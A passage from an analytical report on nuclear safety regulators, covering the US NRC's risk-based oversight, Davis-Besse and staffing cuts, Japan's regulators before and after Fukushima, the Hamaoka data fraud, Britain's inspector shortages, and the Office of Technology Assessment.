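or about once in 87,000 years. Shared faults account for nearly two-thirds of this risk, so the owner would gain more by separating the fuel supplies than by servicing each generator more carefully. A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences.

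Now suppose that a storm cuts the outside power while one generator is out of service for maintenance. The remaining generator fails with probability 0.03 and the crews fail with probability 0.1, so the chance of core damage is 0.003. The event is a significant precursor even if the remaining generator starts normally.

A hundred such plants would average one core-damage accident of this type every 870 years, far too rarely to test the estimate. But every year some generators fail to start, and the NRC can count those failures.

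Probabilistic risk assessment covers only the failures that analysts have thought of. Its first large application was a study directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which the NRC published in 1975. The study concluded that reactor accidents were less likely than fires or air crashes and would do less harm. Critics objected to such confident comparisons, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its approval of the report's summary. The Three Mile Island accident, two months later, was of a type that the body of the report had correctly identified as a risk.

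### The oversight process of 2000

By the 1990s most of the complaints about the NRC came from the firms it regulated. A consulting firm hired by several utilities reported in 1994 that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41 per cent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Longstreth and colleagues show that official reviewers found the NRC both too strict and too lenient. In 1997 its inspector general criticized its strict enforcement of every rule after a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, because this drew attention to matters of little importance for safety. The same year GAO criticized it for tolerating declining performance at some plants.

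Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the NRC's appropriation, threatened in 1998 to cut its budget by about a third. The agency responded with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced at all plants in April 2000 to make the NRC's judgements predictable by tying them to risk. Plants report numerical indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors add findings. Where the NRC can calculate the risk, it gives each finding a colour based on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage.

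| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspections continue and the plant fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the problem and its cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A deeper inspection that looks for related weaknesses |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A broad inspection of the whole plant, with senior NRC managers involved |

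This protected the utilities from arbitrary inspectors, but it also gave the inspectors an agreed reason to intervene. The NRC gave up some discretion under industry pressure but kept an inspection system with real consequences, whereas Bernstein's theory would predict that a regulator of this age would simply give way.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The new process was less than two years old when it failed to catch the worst near miss in decades, again at Davis-Besse. In early 2001 workers at a plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the plant the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor, then agreed to let it run until 16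 February 2002.

In March, workers discovered that boric acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's thin stainless-steel lining, which had begun to bulge, was holding back cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

Signs of corrosion had been visible for years. Rust particles kept clogging air filters inside the building, and a photograph from 2000 showed reddish deposits streaming down the lid. Resident inspectors worked at the plant every day, INPO's teams had visited, and the plant's indicators were green. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for doing so.

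Deception was only part of the explanation, because the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Staff had supported the delay with a risk estimate that considered cracked nozzles but left out corrosion of the lid. Risk assessment had thus made it easier to justify a decision the company wanted, and the precursor programme could help only after somebody had found the hole. The programme later estimated that the damage had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to a core accident. It found no other significant precursor for at least two decades afterwards.

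The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years, ordered regular inspections of reactor lids across the industry, and reorganised how it followed up on operating experience. It made these changes without a disaster, whereas the FAA acted on the helicopter route near Washington only after one. Davis-Besse's owner had put production ahead of safety, yet the NRC still does not generally use financial information to oversee plants, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025).

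### Fees, and a boom that did not come

The NRC bills applicants and plants a little over $300 an hour for work on their own licences and inspections. It divides most of the remaining cost among licence holders as an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each reactor. A 1990 law required it to recover about 100 per cent of its budget. Congress lowered the share to 90 per cent in the 2000s, then restored full recovery in a 2019 law, except for activities such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC expects fees to cover $756 million of an $892 million budget, or 85 per cent.

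The NRC has no funding floor like the FDA's. Congress sets its total budget, and the fees mostly determine who pays, so any cut saves the industry money almost immediately. When reactors close, as about a dozen did between 2012 and 2022, the owners of the remaining reactors pay more of the fixed costs and have more reason to press for a smaller agency. The 2019 law also capped the annual fee for operating reactors. If the NRC hires people for applications that never arrive, it has nobody to bill for their hours.

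The NRC grew after 2005, when Congress offered tax incentives for new reactors. By 2007 it expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors. According to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017), its budget rose 57 per cent between fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2011, and its workforce grew from 3,100 to nearly 4,000. Natural gas then became cheap and the Fukushima accident revived public fears. Utilities dropped most of their plans, and only two of the new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, went into service.

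In 2014 the NRC began Project Aim to cut its budget by 10 per cent by 2020 and return staffing to about its 2005 level. GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) found that the agency had cut 587 full-time posts since its staffing peak, but had no goals for the size or skills of its workforce beyond the next two years and no systematic record of its employees' skills. GAO warned that the agency could shrink just when it needed to grow. The NRC adopted GAO's recommendations and began forecasting its work five years ahead.

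| Date | Staff | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | 3,100 | Before the expected boom |
| Fiscal 2011 | Nearly 4,000 | Peak, as the boom faded |
| July 2024 | 2,957 | After Project Aim and further cuts |
| June 2026 | 2,477 | After the departures of 2025 |

The agency cut staff as demand fell, so it could reasonably claim that it was matching its staff to its work. But training a reactor specialist takes years, and applications can collapse or return much faster than that. Keeping specialists through a decade of low demand would have meant charging plants for people they did not need at the time, or asking taxpayers to pay.

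### The losses of 2024 to 2026

Demand for new reactors did return, with several companies developing smaller or more advanced designs and politicians of both parties wanting them built. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) reported that the NRC was struggling to hire and keep the staff to license such designs, and had not checked whether its recruitment incentives worked. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 gave the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more, and award hiring and performance bonuses.

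GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The agency gave 18 people performance bonuses totalling $335,000 and did not use its new powers over hiring and pay. Officials told GAO that they had been occupied with a reorganisation and first needed a full inventory of their workforce. The inventory depended on a new planning tool, which the agency had delayed several times and now expected to finish by the end of 2026. The agency had a plan for using the powers but no measures for judging whether they helped. GAO recommended that it fix both problems, having made similar recommendations in 2017 and 2023.

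Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the agency's new direction, gives more detail from the full report. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The departure rate rose from 7.6 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 12.4 per cent in fiscal 2025. The NRC dismissed only four people, but a federal hiring freeze kept it from replacing many of those who left. By spring 2026 it was again gaining more people than it lost.

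The fee system partly explains why the pay powers went unused. Officials told GAO that they would struggle to justify raises for a few specialists without raising pay for everyone in the same job series, which would probably increase applicants' fees. Half of the stakeholders GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff. An inspector general's report found that a third of the NRC's employees could already retire, double the government average, and that filling a job took 148 days on average, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

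GAO wrote that "most stakeholders and NRC officials told us they were not concerned" about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. This is only partly reassuring, because these are opinions, some from people whose companies want quick reviews and some from officials describing their own agency. GAO also said it was too soon to assess whether new ways of working had made up for the lost staff.

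### Executive Order 14300

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within a year. Fixed caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants would enforce the deadlines, because the agency could not keep billing for a review that overran. FDA reviewers also work to deadlines, but an applicant's fee does not depend on how long the review takes. Under a cap, the NRC would have to find other money for a difficult review or finish it sooner. This should discourage reviewers from asking pointless questions, but it could also discourage them from asking necessary ones.

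The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to reorganise in consultation with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The NRC announced the reorganisation in February 2026, saying it would consolidate functions and speed up decisions. By July 2026, the NRC was working on more than 25 sets of new rules.

The first major change to reactor rules under the order came in October 2026. It lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Repeating a sound fuel test would waste time, and the NRC says it will still review each application independently. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that the NRC will depend on departments that accept different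 risks and may classify some of their data. The departments also sponsor the projects, so the change looks a little like a step back towards the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of its safety advisory committee, whose doubts about Fermi 1 the old commission had overridden. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027 unless it drew serious objections, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues. It would no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it would lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Skipping routine licence renewals seems reasonable, but it is less clear why faster licensing requires less outside criticism of the agency's research.

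The NRC may also cut inspections. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported on an internal proposal to reduce yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent, though officials said it would not affect resident inspectors. Visiting specialists cover subjects such as security and radiation protection, and one NRC employee told her that these specialists had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The oversight process allows fewer inspections where the risk is low, but Davis-Besse was also rated green. An agency that inspects less will also find fewer precursors, which could then seem to justify the cuts.

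The NRC's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut spending by 8.1 per cent and funded posts by 7 per cent, to 2,606. About four-fifths of the saving would go to licensees as lower fees. The inspector general's office, whose reports had exposed much of what went wrong at Davis-Besse, would lose 24 per cent. Even excluding that office's posts, the request would fund slightly more staff than the NRC had in June 2026. The agency's immediate difficulty is therefore more in finding and keeping qualified people than in having the money to pay them.

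### Removing commissioners

Five commissioners head the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden, without citing any of these grounds.

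Such limits rest on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The Court returned to the question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member whom Trump removed from the same commission in March 2025. That September the Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and at the December hearing most justices seemed inclined to side with him.

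The legal protection had already failed Hanson in practice. A commissioner who expects to be dismissed for an unwelcome vote is less independent than the statute provides for, even if a court might eventually award back pay. Elections are supposed to change policy, and defenders of presidential control argue that an agency nobody can direct is unaccountable. But the NRC's commissioners also vote on individual licences, and a president who has promised new reactors has an obvious interest in the result. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told Nilsen that political influence on a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk.

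### Fewer people, faster reviews

The remaining commissioners disagree about what the departures mean. Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, and called this "an unsustainable dynamic". According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he said interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people, and the agency would eventually ask more of its staff than they could do.

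At the same hearing, Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, acknowledged the unusually high attrition but said the agency was "working smarter, not harder", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). He argues that in the 2000s the NRC should have changed how it made decisions instead of hiring large numbers of people for an expected wave of applications. Officials told GAO that the new methods could reduce staffing needs by about 300 posts.

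Nieh has some evidence. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first American BWRX-300, a small reactor planned for Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review. It had once expected such a review to take 36 months. In the 2000s it had far more staff but took nearly four years to license the Vogtle reactors, so more people do not guarantee faster reviews.

But Vogtle's licence covered both building and operating the reactors, whereas Clinch River's covers only construction, and its owner must apply again for permission to operate. The NRC had also approved the Clinch River site in 2019, and Canada's regulator had reviewed the same design. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the new methods achieved. The speed of the review also does not show whether a smaller staff found everything a larger one would have, and a fault missed at Davis-Besse took years to come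 to light.

Crowell accepts that the reviews have become faster. According to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, he worries that the agency, which has so far handled applications more or less one at a time, will struggle when several different designs arrive together. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem in the 1960s. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Nieh can answer that today's reviewers have better methods and can reuse earlier work. Whether that is enough will become clear only when the expected applications arrive, which will be too late to train any extra specialists the NRC needs.

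## Nuclear regulators in Japan and Britain

Japan and Britain both let their nuclear regulators run short of expertise when a serious reactor accident seemed unlikely. Japanese officials changed jobs too often to master the subject, and British inspectors could earn more in the industry they inspected. Britain loosened its pay rules before any disaster, while Japan replaced its regulator only after three reactors had melted down.

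### Japan's regulator before 2011

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in January 2001, sixteen months after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura that killed two workers. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had abandoned a similar arrangement in 1974. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines and double-checked NISA's reviews, but it could not give companies orders.

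Ministry officials typically changed posts every two or three years, so an official might regulate reactors and then go back to promoting energy. From 2003 NISA could ask a new technical body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, for inspections and analysis, but NISA's officials still had to know what to ask for.

On the evening of 11 March 2011, NISA's director-general, an economics graduate, asked the prime minister to declare a nuclear emergency. Neither the director-general nor the officials with him could properly answer the prime minister's questions about the reactors or the law, according to the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The committee also found that NISA's small staff put domestic paperwork first and had little contact with foreign regulators. NISA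 knew that Japan's rules needed revising in line with international standards but mostly failed to revise them.

### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

The four reactors at the centre of the disaster stood on the Pacific coast, on ground 10 metres above sea level. Their owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), revised its estimate of the highest likely tsunami several times.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
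|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Highest wave at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Past tsunamis with reliable historical records | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m |
| 2008 | An earthquake like that of 1896, but off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2008–09 | A model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | More than 9 m |

The 2002 estimate used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose tsunami subcommittee included many power company employees. TEPCO sent the result to NISA, which made no particular comment, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

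That July a government earthquake committee published a more worrying assessment. In 1896 an earthquake off northern Japan had caused a tsunami that killed about 22,000 people. The committee thought a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the same ocean trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any one stretch.

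The committee's estimate of six per cent in 30 years is roughly one in 500 a year. An official who thought the committee had only a one in ten chance of being right would still have put the risk at one in 5,000 a year. If such a wave would flood the reactors' power supplies, that risk is about twice the threshold for the American NRC's most serious rating of a safety problem. Flooding can also disable every generator at once.

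In August 2002, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of such an earthquake off Fukushima. According to a TEPCO email that emerged in court years later, the company's staff resisted for about 40 minutes. NISA settled for a promise to look into the basis of the assessment.

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission finished revising its earthquake guidelines, after five years of work by a subcommittee with no tsunami specialists. The new guidelines said plants must withstand even a very rare tsunami, but the regulators never set out how to calculate one or how to judge whether a plant's defences were good enough. NISA told companies to check their existing plants against the guidelines, which prompted TEPCO to do the calculation it had avoided in 2002.

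The calculation TEPCO received in spring 2008 gave a wave of 15.7 metres at the southeast of the site and water up to 2.6 metres deep around the reactor buildings. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) records that TEPCO began studying countermeasures, but then decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research instead. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, TEPCO later said the calculation was a trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO had no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, but the reliable records covered only a few centuries.

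Evidence about the older Jogan tsunami was also accumulating. A timeline from Nuclear Engineering International shows that the seismologist Kenji Satake briefed NISA on it in February 2009. In June another expert asked at an official meeting why TEPCO's safety review had ignored it. The next month NISA accepted the review and left TEPCO to respond as research progressed. TEPCO gave NISA results of its test calculations in August and September, but NISA did not ask the company to build anything.

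TEPCO did not show NISA the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, at a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded the site to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. The flooding disabled the emergency power systems. The cores of three reactors melted, and more than 110,000 people left their homes.

### Capture, ignorance or weak powers?

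Japan's parliament, the National Diet, held its own inquiry, which reported in July 2012. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called their relationship a typical example of regulatory capture.

There is direct evidence of the industry's influence. In 1992, for example, a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission asked power companies to draft the reasons why Japanese plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. The group then concluded that the plants did not need to prepare for one. Such a power loss later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

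But much of the failure to prepare for the tsunami could also have happened at an honest agency that did not know enough. NISA learned of the highest estimate only days before the disaster. Its staff were busy with earthquake checks, and the methods for estimating the risk of reactor damage from a tsunami were immature. The Investigation Committee also described a disincentive to ask for more protection, because doing so could look like admitting that the existing protection had been inadequate.

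When an agency gets most of its knowledge from the companies it regulates, it is hard to tell whether it is ignorant or captured. In 2002 NISA asked the right question but could not, or would not, insist on an answer. A regulator with its own tsunami specialists could have done the calculation itself.

Weak legal powers explain less, because the minister could order a company to alter or shut a plant that did not meet technical standards, which included protection against tsunamis. The government had nevertheless chosen since 1992 to leave preparations for severe accidents to the companies, and even these voluntary measures did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis. The law was less clear about whether the government could make old plants meet new standards, and parliament changed it in 2012.

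The chairman of the parliamentary inquiry, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese in the same positions might well have done the same. But two other Japanese operators had acted differently. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely after a tsunami of about 13 metres. The owner of the Tokai plant, south of Fukushima, had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept working.

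It is less certain that a government order would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected evacuees' claims against the state, with one justice dissenting. The majority reasoned that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami estimated in 2008, which came over the site from the southeast. Japanese practice before the accident was to keep water off the site, without also waterproofing the buildings. The actual tsunami was much larger and also came from the east, so the seawall would probably not have kept it out. One justice who agreed with the result still found both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow" to assess the danger.

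Courts have also disagreed about TEPCO's former executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that they could have foreseen a massive tsunami and ordered them to pay compensation, but a higher court later overturned the award, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. These rulings decide only who must pay. NISA failed at its job by not demanding a wall, even if that wall would have been too low.

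### The replacement

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. Five commissioners head it, and the prime minister needs parliament's consent to appoint them. It is attached to the environment ministry, but the law protects its independence. Existing reactors must meet its new safety standards before they can run again.

The founding law also has a "no-return rule", under which the NRA's staff may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power. The rule is meant to stop staff from worrying about what their next boss will think. It allowed exceptions in the first five years, and officials have read it as covering only the promotional departments of a ministry. In March 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which brought in about 400 technical staff and roughly doubled the NRA's size.

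The industry ministry kept close ties to the NRA despite these rules. By July 2022, former ministry officials held the three most senior posts in the NRA's secretariat. That December, the NRA admitted that its staff had met ministry officials privately to discuss letting reactors run beyond 60 years, before the commissioners had considered the subject. In February 2023, the commissioners approved the rules needed for the extension by four to one. The dissenter, a geologist, said the change would not make reactors safer.

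The NRA has been much tougher than NISA on individual plants. Japan had 54 power reactors before the accident, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after finding serious security failures, and it lifted the ban in December 2023. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026.

In November 2024 the NRA refused for the first time to let a reactor restart. The reactor was Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan. Its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building, and had also rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, which the NRA discovered in 2020. Stigler's theory does not predict decisions this costly to an established company. But the memory of Fukushima is still strong, so the NRA has not yet had to make such decisions in a quiet period.

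### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA had less success in detecting false data at Hamaoka, a plant southwest of Tokyo in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, needed to show how strongly the ground might shake. Chubu told the NRA it had calculated 20 seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. In fact, employees chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

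Suppose a company calculates 200 waves with an average strength of 100 but wants to use one with a strength of 80. It discards most of the stronger waves and presents the one it wants alongside 19 others that also average about 80. That wave is the closest to the average of the 20 the regulator sees, so checking the arithmetic will not reveal the fraud. To detect it, the regulator would have to see all 200 waves or calculate its own.

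The NRA accepted Chubu's estimate of earthquake shaking in September 2023, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. It discovered the manipulation only because a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025. NRA staff interviewed the whistleblower and met Chubu several times, and the company admitted the misconduct in December, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). The NRA then scrapped its review of the plant and began inspecting Chubu's headquarters on 26 January 2026. It also discussed revoking the plant's permit, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026).

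The government had treated an earlier whistleblower far worse. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the ministry that TEPCO was hiding cracks in its reactors. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the cover-up until 2002.

In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers reported that at least 208 of Chubu's 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, including concealment and false explanations. Employees felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications to restart two reactors. It submitted an improvement plan in November.

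The affair is evidence against the idea that the NRA protects its industry. It also suggests that absorbing a technical body did not by itself make the NRA able, or perhaps suspicious enough, to detect a company that selected its evidence. Davis-Besse's owner had also misled the American NRC, which, like the NRA, had more technical staff than NISA.

### Britain's shortage of inspectors

Britain set up its Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in 1960, after a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale spread radioactive material across the countryside. The inspectorate became part of the Health and Safety Executive in 1975. It licensed nuclear sites and could stop work on them. But it had to pay inspectors under civil service rules, and the companies it regulated wanted to hire the same engineers.

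The problem dated back to at least the 1980s. Hansard's record of a parliamentary exchange, *Nuclear Installations Inspectorate*, shows that ministers raised new inspectors' salaries by £4,000 from April 1986 and agreed another £5,000 from September 1987. After Sizewell B opened in 1995, Britain built no more reactors for decades, so few young engineers entered the field and the inspectorate's staff grew older.

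Inspectors once refused to work overtime for 18 months in a pay dispute, according to The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears*. Edwards's *Nuclear watchdog exposes safety crisis* reported that the inspectorate had cut back inspections of nuclear plants while other work piled up. An official pay review in October 2006 found that inspectors' salaries were 10 to 12 per cent below the market, according to Prospect's *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout*. Prospect, the inspectors' union, had an interest in emphasising the gap, but the government's own adviser later reached a similar conclusion.

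By then the government wanted new nuclear plants. *Skills shortage threatens Britain's nuclear drive* (Pagnamenta, 2008) reported that 16 people were assessing new reactor designs, work that the Health and Safety Executive said needed at least 40. Tim Stone, the government's adviser, found in December 2008 that the inspectorate had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228. He recommended paying recruits a quarter more and giving existing staff a rise, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. The union expected another 50 inspectors to retire within five years.

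The companies already paid for most of the inspectorate's work through fees for inspectors' time, so lack of money was not the main obstacle. The inspectorate still could not offer inspectors competitive salaries.

In 2011 the government moved the inspectorate into a new agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still within the Health and Safety Executive. The Energy Act 2013 made ONR a separate public corporation from 1 April 2014. It still recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but has more freedom over pay.

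| Date | Staff | Shortage or age |
|---|---|---|
| After October 2006 | About 150 inspectors | 35 too few for existing work |
| December 2008 | 169 trained inspectors | 59 too few for the expected workload |
| 2011 | 220 technical staff | 60 per cent over 57 |
| 2014 | Not stated | 40 per cent of technical staff over 57 |

The figures do not cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that recruitment was improving before ONR gained its independence, so the legal change cannot explain the whole recovery. Just before the change, ONR's deputy chief executive said it was "running just to stand still" despite a "massive" recruitment programme (Leftly, *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*).

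ONR employed more than 600 people by the early 2020s, including support staff and people hired for new duties. Some of those duties came from Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, which had checked that no British nuclear material was going missing. ONR needed 10 to 12 more inspectors by 2019 to take over these checks. It warned of a "limited pool of expertise", and Pollution Solutions Online reported that qualified people could earn up to £99,000 a year.

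Higher pay could attract specialists from industry but could not quickly increase their number, so ONR set up a training academy, which doubled its capacity to teach its own staff, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *HR Director features in Nuclear Institute’s journal* (2019). It also considers engineers with no background in nuclear power or other hazardous industries, and pays them on a separate scale while they qualify. Britain made more use of its freedom over pay than the American NRC has. ONR had a practical reason to do so, since it could recover the cost of training and salaries from an industry that needed its approval.

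### The taskforce of 2025

Once ONR had more staff, most criticism of nuclear regulation was about cost and delay. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), published on 24 November, set out his taskforce's 47 recommendations. It concluded that a fragmented system had led to "conservative and costly decisions not proportionate to the actual risk being managed" (quoted in Building, *Government-commissioned report says risk-averse policies ramping up prices*). It argued, among other things, that rules on workers' exposure to radiation were too strict, and it proposed that one commission take the final decisions that several regulators now share.

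The criticism applies to more than the inspectors. One of the taskforce's best-known examples came from environmental rules, which led to about £700 million of measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset. Costs there are also high for reasons other than regulation, including expensive finance and suppliers that had not built a British reactor since the 1990s. The taskforce makes a good case that duplicate approvals waste money, but it is harder to say how much cheaper the plants would be without them.

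According to e-mc2.gr's *UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds*, a coalition of 25 civil society groups said the taskforce's interim proposals lacked "credibility and rigour" and warned against weakening safety rules. The review's terms gave grounds for this suspicion, since they called for "radical reforms" that would speed up construction without compromising safety. But ONR welcomed the final report. A regulator's support for changes to its own procedures does not by itself show whether it is using good judgement or giving way to political pressure.

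The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle within days. Its later plan gave each nuclear project one lead regulator immediately and promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The lead regulator will need experienced staff to carry out these reforms safely, because an inspector who does not fully understand a hazard can always ask for another study or barrier, but needs more knowledge to decide that a plant can safely do without one.

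## Technical bodies that were closed or nearly closed

The American agencies described so far all still exist, which makes them a poor sample for learning why agencies last. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 agencies publish useful reports and 20 don't, and that half of each group survives. The reports make no difference to survival in this example, since 40 of the 50 survivors published them and so did 40 of the 50 closed agencies. But someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that useful reports help agencies survive.

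Looking only at survivors can also make agencies seem more durable than they are. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Herbert Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, but it left out any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (David Lewis, 2002) counted such short-lived bodies and found that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997.

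### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's own agencies. They had recently fought the Nixon administration over missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and felt outmatched. The office opened in 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it published about 750 reports and papers in all and received $21.3 million in its last full year. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, though contractors brought the total to around 200.

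No law required Congress to consult OTA before passing a bill, so its influence depended on busy people paying attention. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) describes a representative who asked whether OTA's one-page summaries could be double-spaced. Some reports changed decisions. In 1983 OTA found no scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees for security, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. Congress used options from OTA's review to save several hundred million dollars, enough to run OTA for about a decade.

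OTA was not neutral at first. Members of its congressional oversight board placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, ended this patronage. He also drew up OTA's own list of subjects to study, with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. He clashed with a senator over the list and left after less than 18 months.

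John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, had OTA serve the committees again. A committee chairman would ask for a study with the agreement of the senior member from the other party. The board, which had equal numbers of members from each party and each chamber, then had to approve it. OTA's staff assembled a panel of people with opposing interests in the subject and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out several policies and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.

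Political scientist Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* explains this neutrality as a survival strategy. An expert in the executive branch works for one president and is under pressure to show loyalty, but OTA worked for many committees and both parties. Any of them could damage it, so it was safest when it favoured none.

### Did neutrality leave OTA without supporters?

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) accounted for less than 1 per cent of that budget, but closing it would provide 11 per cent of the cut. It would also show that the new majority was willing to abolish a whole agency.

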